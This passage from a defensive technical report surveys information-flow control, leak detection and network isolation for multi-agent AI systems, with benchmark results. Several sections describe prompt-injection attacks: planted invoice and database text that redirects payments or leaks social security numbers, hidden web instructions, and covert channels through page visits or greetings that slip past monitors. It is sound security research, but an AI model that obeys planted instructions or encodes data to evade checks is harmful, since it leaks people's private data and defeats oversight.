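The way agents are connected affects how far labels spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, without using language models. Five agents shared the calls, and each kept any sensitive label it picked up. When four calls in each task introduced sensitive data, the share of calls with a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher with every message relayed through a central orchestrator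 than with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate. An orchestrator picks up labels even from messages that it only passes on.

However, direct links take a lot of work to monitor, since five fully connected agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents reduced the spread in every layout. But even the ideal layout left many calls with sensitive labels, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a label, with authorisation, so that data can flow further.

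### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on an idea by Simon Willison, the dual-LLM pattern, and Girrens and Wang (2026) describe its design in *SPA*. For an invoice, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program, which might read the invoice, extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the account and pay.
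2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. Results never go back to the privileged model, so nothing in the invoice can change the plan.
3. When the program has to make sense of outside text, a quarantined model reads it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. (CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they aren't tokens that an agent presents to a service.)
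5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a policy for that tool.

In attack (b), the planted request can't add a step that mails out the ledger. In attack (a), the fixed plan isn't enough, as the front-door attack by Ji and colleagues showed, so the company also needs a policy that accepts account numbers only from the ledger. As Girrens and Wang point out, CaMeL's guarantees depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

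Committing to a plan in advance also prevents a lot of useful work, as *SecureClaw*'s test showed. According to Costa and colleagues, the right sequence of actions in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks depends on data the agent hasn't read yet.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text in variables

Costa and colleagues called their own system FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System). Its main model can keep planning while it works, but the program hides from it any text that would make its context less trusted:

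1. The mail tool returns an email in separate fields, each with its own label. The main model sees the trusted fields, perhaps the time of arrival. The program stores the untrusted body and shows the model only a variable name.
2. The main model can ask an isolated model without tools to extract the amount from that variable. The answer goes into a second variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The main model puts variable names into a tool call, and the program fills in the values.
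4. A policy engine checks the label of the call and the label of each argument separately.

Because the main model never reads the invoice, its context stays trusted and it can still order transfers. The policy can also be more precise. For example, it could require a trusted payee but allow the payment reference to come from the invoice.

Sometimes the main model's next step depends on something in the hidden text. FIDES lets the main model request an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no, and records that type in the label. An untrusted "yes" carries at most one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may allow the main model to act on it. This is a form of declassification, called endorsement when it raises trust without affecting secrecy. If the isolated model had to pick one of 40 verified suppliers, the invoice could influence only that choice, which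 carries about 5.3 bits. An attacker might get the wrong supplier paid but couldn't introduce a new account number.

Without defences, 152 of the planted attacks succeeded against a simple agent using GPT-4o. Hiding text in variables cut this to 21. Some attacks still succeeded because the model could open the variables. Adding the label checks cut the number to zero. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged none was real. With the checks on, FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average, eight percentage points more than the simple agent with the same checks. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16 points.

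Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This favoured FIDES, because a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The tested version left out the fixed answer types, so the figures don't measure how well those work.

### Releasing one value for one purpose

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) narrows declassification further. A trusted program checks an untrusted value and releases it for one field of one tool. If an error log contains the name of the file that caused a crash, the program may release that name for the field that specifies which file to edit. The released name can't be used to choose the tool, mark the change as approved or supply a command. Other text from the log can go into a comment, but it stays untrusted if another agent reads it later.

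The system also tracks what influences the agent's choices. If the log caused the agent to pick a tool, that choice counts as untrusted, even if the agent copied the tool's name from a trusted list. In the invoice system, a release could let the invoice's reference number into the reference field of a transfer and nowhere else.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
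| CaMeL, tested by *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo | 0% | 29.9% of harmless tasks |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | None | 50% of tasks, against 84% for an unprotected agent |
| SPA, tested by Girrens and Wang | AgentDojo | 0% | 29.0%, against 53.0% with its label checks off |
| SPA over several requests | An extended AgentDojo | 0.2% | 35.3%, against 62.5% |
| Releases for single fields, tested by Santos-Grueiro | 400 programming tasks | None | 231 tasks completed safely (58%) |

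The tests used different models and tasks, so the results in the table aren't comparable across systems. In these benchmarks, strict tracking reliably stops the attacks, but every system still blocks some legitimate work. SPA, for example, writes a complete plan in advance and checks the labels along every path through it. Most of the plans it rejected passed untrusted tool results to actions that required trusted data, which many legitimate tasks require.

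### Estimating what the model used

Another way to reduce over-tainting is to find out which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) examined calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source projects. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, yet the cautious rule would copy all their labels to it.

Their tool, Sightline, analyses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words when it produces new ones. The researchers proved that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only through attention. But a model often attends to text that it doesn't use, and a small amount of attention can still determine the answer. The researchers therefore trained Sightline on labelled examples to recognise which patterns indicate real use, and set its threshold so that it would miss about 1% of real flows.

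At that setting, Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of the false flows, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the label creep and let no attack through the integrity check. It takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. For a closed model, it can run an open model on the same text to estimate what the closed model used.

The 1% is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used for calibration. An attacker who writes text that looks unused would break that condition. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* suggests a related approach, in which labels record how much information an output carries about each input. A company would then have to decide how much influence it could let untrusted data have on a payment.

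### NeuroTaint and TaintBench

The systems so far follow data through a program. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, instead reconstruct its path afterwards from a log of what the agent did. The paper appeared in April 2026 and presents a tool called NeuroTaint, which looks for three kinds of flow:

- **Changed wording.** A web page contains hidden text that tells an agent to put a confidential patient note into a report "in polished analyst language". No phrase from the note survives, but its meaning does.
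- **Influence on a decision.** A poisoned search result describes a new procedure for submitting data, and the agent sends its research to the attacker. The text of the procedure doesn't appear in what it sends.
- **Persistence in memory.** An agent saves a confidential forecast on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday, in a new session with a new log.

To match a source with later text whose wording has changed, NeuroTaint tries four tests in turn. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for sequences of characters that the two texts share. It then compares their meaning numerically, first as a whole and then passage by passage, in case one short instruction is hidden in a long document.

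If these tests find nothing, NeuroTaint gives a language model two versions of the agent's history, one with the suspect text replaced by something neutral, and prompts it to judge whether the agent would still have made the same tool call. NeuroTaint treats a "no" as evidence that the text influenced the call. To follow data through memory, it saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when an agent retrieves it.

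Cai and colleagues also built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 frameworks. In half of them, data from an untrusted source reaches or influences a sensitive action. The other half have no such flow, although many of them contain both an untrusted source and a sensitive action. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini.

| Result on TaintBench | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
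| Influence on decisions found, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flows across sessions or agents found, out of 30 | 28 | 5 |
| False alarms in 200 scenarios without a flow | 16 | 106 |
| False alarms when texts only shared a topic, out of 14 | 14 | 9 |
| F1 score, which combines missed flows and false alarms | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The comparison is limited evidence about FIDES as a defence, because FIDES blocks actions before they happen, whereas TaintBench tests whether it can identify flows. FIDES assumes that everything in a context might influence the next action, so it is bound to raise false alarms on this test. It also reported nothing in four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 missed flows. This may be because of how the researchers connected it to those frameworks. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark of unsafe actions, the two systems scored within 0.001 of each other.

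NeuroTaint's own result also needs some caution. The team that designed NeuroTaint wrote the test scenarios. For the safe control cases, the researchers increased the threshold for treating texts as similar in meaning from the usual 0.60 to 0.95, which tends to reduce false alarms in the cases where the benchmark counts them. NeuroTaint also raised a false alarm in every scenario where the texts merely shared a topic, which would be a serious weakness for a company whose invoices all look alike.

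### Guarantees and judgements

FIDES and CaMeL guarantee that forbidden data can't flow directly into a protected action, however clever the attack, as long as the labels and policies are right and every call goes through the checks. Sightline bounds its average error. NeuroTaint relies on similarity scores and on another model's estimate of what an agent would have done. Planted text in the log could mislead that model too.

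*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's judgement with fixed rules. A model reads the request and the agents' messages and assigns labels such as "credential access" or "external send". An ordinary program then carries the labels from agent to agent and delays irreversible actions until it has examined the whole chain. If one agent reads a credential, another rewrites it and a third tries to mail it out, the program blocks the message even though each step looked harmless.

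Across four benchmarks, this cut the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. When the researchers disguised the harmful requests with known jailbreaks, between 19.1% and 32.3% succeeded. Agents still completed around nine in ten harmless tasks, far more than with the strict systems. The same labels always lead to the same decision under the rules, but if the labelling model makes a mistake, the rules can fail to block an attack.

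The two approaches can support each other. Strict tracking can give a content check every record that might have influenced an outgoing message, as *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow (2026)* does. NeuroTaint is more useful for investigation because its analysis runs after the agent has acted.

### Labels between agents

When one agent sends another a message, the message must carry its labels. Otherwise the second agent receives the attacker's text as trusted output from the first, which is the laundering that Triedman and colleagues described. *Agentic AI Defense (2026)* tested such a handover. When the message passed through the control layer, the second agent also received the untrusted label, and the layer blocked that agent's sensitive tool call. The layer did not cover messages sent by any other route, and the code in attack (c) opens such a route.

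A network can also contain the damage by using separate agents. *Language-Based Agent Control (2026)* lets a sub-agent use tools until it reads untrusted data, after which the labels restrict what it can do. This is looser than CaMeL, whose quarantined model never has tools. The company could start a fresh sub-agent for each email, so that a bad invoice in one email wouldn't affect the agent handling the next.

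#### Summaries

Long-running agents lose labels even without a handover. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the program has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each appeared in the conversation as a user message, although it mixed the user's words with text from documents and tools.

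This undermines systems such as Progent, which derive permissions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues adapted Progent to write a new policy for each request. In one test, the user had told the agent which account to pay the rent into, and an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain data. After the summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the summary, its policy allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases, and a second policy generator's did so in 59%. Neither generator ever allowed it when working from the user's own words.

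Better summaries can't fully solve this. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees text without knowing who wrote it:

P(accept a genuine record) − P(accept a forged record) ≤ D

D measures how well any test could distinguish genuine records from forged ones, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a perfect distinction. In their summaries, the strongest models often flagged planted instructions, because genuine records rarely contain commands to a model. A forged account number in the usual format has no such telltale sign, so D is zero and the system accepts forged records as often as genuine ones.

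The researchers' fix is to give the agent the summary but send the permission system the user's own messages. Each message gets a cryptographic code on arrival, and the permission system also receives a record of the messages' order and number. If anything is missing or altered, the permission system permits no actions. An attacker can therefore block the agent but can't write its permissions, and no attack succeeded in 40 repeated AgentDojo episodes.

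This protects a payee that the user has named. It doesn't help when the user lets a document specify the payee, as the invoice company does with its standing instruction. In that case, the system has to authenticate the source of the account number.

#### Shared memory and protocols

Girrens and Wang give a two-day version of the invoice attack. On Monday, an agent saves the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. SPA stores the account number with its untrusted label and shows the planning model only a description of the saved data. When Tuesday's plan retrieves the number, the label is still attached, so the label check blocks the payment. With label checks on, later requests reused saved results in 89.9% of the cases where they could, compared with 95.4% without the checks.

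Labelling each item in memory separately also keeps one bad note from making a whole session untrusted. *AgentKernel (2026)* proposes labelling items this way, and keeps each agent's memory private unless someone explicitly shares it. The survey *Always-On Agents (2026)* warns that corrupt data can otherwise spread through a shared memory faster than each agent's own checks can contain it, because every agent trusts that memory.

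Labels are harder to preserve between products from different companies. In March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog still listed a proposal for standard trust and sensitivity annotations as a draft. GitHub and OpenAI had helped write the proposal after running into gaps while using MCP. A standard format would solve only part of the problem, since a malicious server could label its own output as trusted. The receiving company would have to assign its own label, based on who sent the data and how the sender proved its identity.

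### Influence through choices, and missing labels

FIDES doesn't prevent an agent from revealing a secret through its choice of actions. Suppose an agent can read a card number and is also allowed to visit two harmless public pages. A planted instruction could make it write the number in binary, then visit the first page for each 0 and the second for each 1. None of these requests contains any part of the card number, but someone who could see the visits could reconstruct all 16 digits from only 54 of them.

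Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but argue that closing it completely would mean forbidding nearly every action with publicly visible effects once an agent had read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)* objects that attackers can make such leaks efficient, and offers a stronger guarantee that also covers how data influences an agent's choices. This guarantee accounts for the randomness of language models, but not for what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

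By default, Microsoft's version of FIDES treats results from unlabelled tools as untrusted and public. Treating them as untrusted is cautious, but treating them as public can expose confidential data. If a developer forgot to label the ledger tool, the confidentiality check would let the report agent mail the ledger to anyone. The integrity check might still stop the message if the developer had configured the mail tool to refuse untrusted requests.

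A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. If a caller persuades an employee to copy an attacker's bank details into the ledger, every later payment takes its account number from a source the company trusts. The labels would correctly show that the number came from the ledger, and the transfer would go ahead.

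## Stopping confidential data from leaking between agents

Taint labels show which records might have influenced a message, but not whether the message reveals any of them. Data loss prevention checks the content of each message or output for protected information before delivering it. This check can run on messages between agents, writes to shared memory, the arguments of tool calls and the final output.

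In attack (b), the ledger passes through messages between agents and leaves in the body of an email, which is an argument of the mail tool. The final output might be a short note telling the finance lead that the company has paid an invoice for 4,200 euros, so a check on that note alone would miss the leak.

### What a check on the final output misses

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures how often agents leak confidential data, using 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive fields, of which experts judged about three necessary for the task. For example, a scheduling agent is allowed to pass on a patient's name but not the diagnosis. The researchers ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. They counted any appearance of a sensitive field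 the task didn't need as a leak.

| Where the leak appeared | Share of 4,979 runs |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Their shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of these places, with two agents | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final output was clean but the messages or memory contained a leak. This is a share of all runs, although the paper describes it as the share of violations that an output check misses. Among the runs that leaked anywhere, the final output was clean in about 60%, so an output check misses a larger share of violations than the paper reports.

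Most of these leaks are over-sharing inside the system, and the data may never have reached an outsider. They still matter, because an attacker who later hijacks the receiving agent or reads its logs gets everything it was sent. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' breakdown, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% of runs with a strong one, because the agents passed on too much context. These figures don't support the paper's claim that attacks cause much of the leakage in messages.

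The models tested are old, and newer ones may share less. GPT-4o leaked data through messages in 76.8% of runs and through the final output in 17.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 28.1% and 3.3%. In a smaller test, agents sent unnecessary sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model.

On a separate set of harmless tasks, a filter on the final output cut leaks in that output from 48% to 1%, but internal leakage stayed at 31%. Applying similar redaction to messages and memory in 120 scenarios cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%. It also lowered the share of completed tasks from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents legitimately needed the redacted data.

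### OMNI-LEAK: one planted text and three agents

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sends email. The database has a public table of employees and a private one with their social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the user has permission to see it.

The attacker has no such permission, but can plant text in the department name field of the public table. Later, a manager with full access asks which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted text, fetches the social security numbers and returns them with an instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator passes the numbers and the instruction to the email agent, which sends the email. Access control works as designed throughout, because the manager is entitled to see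 the numbers.

The researchers ran 3,000 trials on each of five models. On average, an attack succeeded once in every 4 to 9 queries with GPT-4.1-mini, 9 to 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17 to 56 with GPT-4.1, depending on the size of the database and on whether the attacker knew its structure. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked about once in 500 queries in one setting and never in the others. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked in this arrangement. Even at one leak in 500 queries, a company where 100 people each made one such query a day would average one leak every five days.

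A strong orchestrator didn't make up for a weak database agent. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed agents built on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, and the stronger one no longer treated it as suspicious.

The user might not notice anything either, because GPT-4.1-mini still answered the user's question correctly in 72% to 87% of runs with an attack in the database. A check on the email tool that compared outgoing mail with the private table would have caught every successful attack, since the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the exact numbers reached the attacker.

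### Copied, paraphrased and encoded records

Leaks are harder to detect when the wording changes. Suppose the supplier ledger contains the entry "Nordhafen Tools, account 4417 0826, paid 4,200 euros". Three kinds of check could look for it in an outgoing message. Pattern matching searches for known strings or formats, such as eight-digit account numbers. A similarity measure converts the entry and the message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how close those lists are. A model-based checker uses a language model to assess whether the message reveals the entry.

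| Version in the message | Pattern matching | Similarity measure | Model-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied: "Nordhafen Tools, account 4417 0826, paid 4,200 euros" | Finds the account number | Gives a very high score | Should recognise the entry |
| Paraphrased: "The toolmaker by the harbour got a little over four thousand" | Finds nothing | May give a high or low score | Will often recognise the entry |
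| Encoded: "Ref. eebh-aicg-ecaa" | Finds nothing | Gives a low score | Recognises it only by working out the code |

The encoded version looks like an ordinary reference number, but it contains both the account number and the amount, with each digit replaced by a letter (a for 0, b for 1, and so on).

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared two of these methods on 1,000 message segments. Markers and patterns found 18% of the leaks, with almost no false alarms. Adding a language model raised this to 93.4%, with false alarms on 4.8% of the clean segments. The benchmark includes encoded leaks, but the researchers don't report how many of those the checker found. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* argues that similarity scores are unreliable for short or rearranged text, but doesn't test this.

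### FlowSeal: choosing the records for a separate checker

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, published in September 2026, presents FlowSeal, a system that combines taint tracking with a model-based checker. FlowSeal protects an assistant that holds private records and corresponds with outsiders. The attackers disguise a request for private data as ordinary work, without planting commands or breaking into anything.

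In the paper's main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it. Emily tries three methods:

- **Shared workspace.** She creates a page of joint notes and asks the agent to fill in its section.
- **Clean-up.** She lists true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the statements it leaves reveal the diagnosis.
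- **Separate channels.** She sends an email telling the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page tells it to write the details there.

An earlier defence used a prompt that tells the agent to verify who is asking and get the owner's consent. It fails when the agent doesn't recognise the task as a request for information. FlowSeal instead runs its check outside the agent's model:

1. Before work starts, the owner or an automatic process registers each protected record, along with who may receive it.
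2. When the agent reads something, a program scans the result for registered records and marks them as tainted. If the agent combines several records in a summary, the summary needs permission for all of them.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the program identifies the recipient. It delivers messages to trusted recipients and refuses messages to blocked ones.
4. For anyone else, it selects the tainted records that this recipient may not receive. If there are none, the message goes through.
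5. Otherwise, a separate model receives only those records and the proposed text, and answers "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

The checker doesn't receive the conversation, so Emily's explanation of why the work is legitimate can't influence it directly. Comparing the text with actual records also helps it recognise paraphrases that would look harmless on their own. However, FlowSeal marks every registered record as tainted at the start, so which records it selects for comparison depends mainly on the recipient. If the ledger has thousands of entries, the checker might have to compare nearly all of them with each email sent to an outsider.

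The researchers ran 105 scenarios three times each and measured the share of sensitive items that leaked:

| Attack | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workspace | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Clean-up | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Across all the attacks tested, including older ones, at most 3.3% of items leaked with FlowSeal. Without the program that intercepts tool calls, leakage in the shared-workspace attack rose to 28.4%. It rose to 24.9% when the program stayed but automatic approval replaced the checker. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack obtained 34.7% of items even though a model advised the agent on privacy, but it obtained none when FlowSeal was used.

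Agents using FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests, compared with 44.7% for the consent prompt and 75.9% for the least restrictive prompt. FlowSeal is much less useful when private data should be shared. When the owner was willing to consent, agents using FlowSeal released the requested items in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences, and they asked for consent less often. FlowSeal also added about $0.017 to the cost of a run and increased delays by 37%.

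The paper proves that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker makes a mistake. The checker sometimes misses a value that is rephrased or buried in a longer sentence, and it can block a harmless message that only names a protected record. In one failure, the agent revealed a health detail that nobody had registered. An attacker might also split a fact across several messages that each look safe.

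The tests exclude prompt injection, so they don't measure protection against attack (b). A hijacked report agent couldn't skip the check, but it would write the text the checker reads, so it could include instructions meant to mislead the checker.

### Maris: structured messages and a check for each recipient

A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by restricting what agents may write to one another. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a reference monitor, a kind of enforcement point, on the messages between agents.

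Agents using Maris must send each other messages with fixed fields, each of a specified type such as a number or a list, instead of free-form prose. The monitor rejects messages in the wrong format and applies the company's policy separately for each recipient. It can block a message, mask particular fields or deliver the message with a logged warning. In the invoice system, messages from the accounts agent to the report agent might have fields for the invoice number, amount and payment status, but none for the supplier ledger.

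In a hospital example, one agent finds patients who need a screening test and another texts them. The messaging agent needs phone numbers, but the supervisor and the medical specialist do not, so Maris masks the numbers in the copies those two receive. The rules can also refer to earlier events. A second rule blocks any text message unless an agent looked up the patients within the past hour, because a patient may have opted out since an older lookup.

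Cui and colleagues tested masking personal data in the hospital system and a travel-booking system, with 20 tasks in each. Without Maris, private data reached a compromised agent in 75% to 100% of tasks. With Maris this never happened, and the agents completed every task. The policy checks took 4.9% of the running time on average. The tests were small and used only one model, GPT-4o-mini, with policies written for the leaks being tested.

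Maris's guarantee depends on what the company's rules cover. A hijacked accounts agent could write a bank account number into a text field meant for a task reference. The number would have the right type, so Maris would catch it only if the company had a rule about the contents of that field.

### Two permitted facts, one protected fact

Some leaks don't appear in any single message. Suppose the company has agreed to keep a supplier's hourly rate confidential. The accounts agent may tell the report agent that invoice 118 was for 4,200 euros, because the report covers spending. The mail reader may tell it that invoice 118 covers 60 hours of work, because the report also covers staffing. The report agent can now work out the protected rate:

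4,200 euros ÷ 60 hours = 70 euros an hour

Neither message contains the number 70, so checking each one separately finds nothing. Taint labels don't help either, because the report agent is allowed to read both facts and therefore anything that combines them.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls this aggregation inference and describes it as unsolved in general. Managers of statistical databases and classified files have faced the same problem for decades. Agents make it harder because the sources they will consult may not be known in advance, and because they are good at connecting information. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that agents can identify people by combining details that don't identify anyone individually.

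Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested defences in 119 scenarios. In their main example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, a second knows what each customer bought, and a third has insurance claims. By questioning all three, an attacker learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infers that he is worried about his heart.

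The researchers compared three ways for the agents to decide whether to answer. In the first, each agent reasons step by step about the current question. In the second, it also estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to discover. In the third, the agents share their histories of questions and answers, then vote, and they refuse if any agent votes against answering.

| Defence | Sensitive questions refused | Harmless tasks completed |
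|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31–39% with two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Estimating the questioner's knowledge and aims | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Shared history and a vote | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The vote gives the best balance because each agent can see what the others have already revealed. In the invoice example, the mail reader would see that the accounts agent had released the total, so it could withhold the hours. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the facts, so a real attacker might succeed less often. But the defences refused many harmless combinations, and combining facts is often the reason for using several agents.

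A simpler defence limits how much the agents may reveal about one thing. *PlanTwin* (2026), a system that controls what a cloud-based planning model learns about local data, gives each object a disclosure budget. Disclosing a field uses up points, and the system refuses any disclosure that would exceed the budget. If invoice 118 had a budget of five points, and its total and hours used three each, the company could release only one of them. This requires no language model, but the point values are rough estimates. The budget would also stop the company from releasing the total together with an unrelated three-point field.

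The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) found that only a few defences address leakage by combination, and that these are the least mature. Keeping an accurate privacy budget over a whole session remains an open problem.

### False alarms, hidden signals and a checker that reads everything

False alarms accumulate when a company checks every internal message. If a task involves 20 clean messages and the checker wrongly blocks 4.8% of them, the chance of at least one false block is about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. The company could reduce the disruption by replacing sensitive values instead of blocking messages. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes a system that can replace an account number with another in the same format when the recipient isn't allowed to see the original. Later agents can keep working with the substitute, and the system handles cases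 where the substitute comes back to the agent that sent the original.

Content checks also miss data that a hijacked agent encodes in harmless-looking choices, as with the page visits that could reveal a card number. For example, the agent could encode data by choosing whether to open each email with "Hello" or "Hi". *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) points out that an agent's messages can follow exactly the expected distribution and still carry extra private information, so the agent could leak data this way while using each greeting as often as it normally does.

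Checking messages for leaks also creates a privacy risk. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026), a guard model reads the sender's memory before deciding whether to allow each message. This gives it the context to recognise subtle leaks, but one program then handles the private data of every agent it protects. Yang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for monitoring in general. A monitor that covers only one agent can miss a leak that spans several, while one that covers the whole network concentrates sensitive data and requires more trust.

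If the checker runs on an outside company's servers, every check may send confidential records to that company. Running the checker locally avoids this but may require a weaker model. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) tests a compromise in which a local model removes private details from a draft before a remote model checks it. This reduced leakage and the cost of checking, but the remote checker could still miss confidential information conveyed by the draft's meaning rather than its exact wording.

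## Restricting network connections

The planted code in attack (c) makes no tool call and sends no message to another agent, so neither the enforcement point nor a content check has anything to examine. The network layer works at a lower level, limiting which addresses anything on the machine can reach, whether the request comes from the agent, one of its tools or code that nobody meant to run.

The usual approach, known as default deny, is to forbid every connection except the few that the agent needs. *Network and resource isolation in AI sandboxes*, by the Security Alliance guide contributors munamwasi, jubos and masterfung, recommends this policy and adds that the permitted list should change during a deployment to match the agent's role and current context. In the invoice system, the mail reader would need the mail server, the accounts agent would need the bank interface and the ledger,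 and the report agent would need the service that sends mail. All three would also need the orchestrator and the language model provider.

### A payment order on its way to the bank

Suppose the accounts agent wants to pay the 4,200-euro invoice. Its order leaves the company's network in five steps:

1. The agent's program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. It writes the order without any bank credential and sends it to an egress proxy, a separate program that makes outside connections on the agents' behalf. (Egress is network traffic that leaves a controlled environment.)
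2. A firewall outside the sandbox compares the destination with its rules. The only rule for outside traffic permits connections to the proxy, and the firewall drops everything else.
3. The proxy works out which agent is calling from its workload identity, and finds the bank interface on that agent's list.
4. The proxy asks a name resolver for the numeric address behind the bank's name. The resolver answers only for names that the company has approved.
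5. The proxy adds the bank credential, opens an encrypted connection to the bank and forwards the order.

| Part | What it can check | What it can refuse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files, processes and requests to the operating system | Access to other programs and to files outside the agent's folder | Where data goes after it leaves |
| Firewall | Numeric addresses and types of connection | Every route except the one to the proxy | Which of several services at one address the agent wants |
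| Name resolver | The name and who is asking for it | Names outside the list | Connections made straight to a numeric address |
| Proxy that leaves the traffic encrypted | The name of the service and the amount of data | Services outside the list | The contents of the request |
| Proxy that decrypts the traffic | The whole request | Particular actions, such as adding a new payee | Whether the company wants this well-formed payment |

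The firewall has to be outside the sandbox, because code that gained full control inside could change any rules there. Name resolution needs its own restriction because a lookup is itself outgoing traffic. A resolver that forwarded every query would leave open a route out of the network that the firewall rules were supposed to close.

A sandbox can be a container or a micro virtual machine (microVM). A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other container. A microVM has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the virtualisation software to reach the host. NVIDIA recommends using virtualisation to keep a coding agent's kernel separate from the host's. It also recommends sandboxing everything the agent's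 software starts, including the startup scripts of MCP servers, because these can run code before the agent calls any tool.

The extra isolation adds little delay or memory use. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, their microVM software, takes under 125 milliseconds to go from a cold start to running a program, and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory per microVM. A company could start a new microVM for every email and discard it afterwards, and the delay would be small compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond.

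Some designs put only the tools in the sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes this approach in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. When a model uses a tool, for instance to write code, AISI runs the action in a sandbox to limit the model's access to external systems.

### Keeping credentials in the proxy

The proxy adds the bank credential in step 5, so the accounts agent never holds it. The agent can't write it to a log, and code planted on the agent's machine can't copy it, which removes two of the ways the thief in attack (d) might get a credential. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a wallet that does something similar, but the proxy is on a different machine from the agent, which protects the credential even if an attacker controls the whole sandbox.

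An attacker inside the sandbox can still send the proxy a payment order and let the proxy attach the credential. The proxy would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The proxy needs narrow rules about what each agent may request, and it can enforce detailed rules only if it decrypts the traffic. But a proxy that decrypts everything and holds every credential is the most valuable target in the network.

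The company should test its network restrictions before relying on them. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a vendor's guide, lists four things to test from inside the sandbox: the public internet, internal addresses, the approved proxies and the credentials. Internal addresses include the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give a machine's credentials to any program on that machine that requests them. A failed connection alone doesn't prove that the sandbox blocked it, because the remote server may have been down. The test should also confirm that approved routes work and that the logs show which agent took each outside action.

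### Why attack (c) fails and attack (b) succeeds

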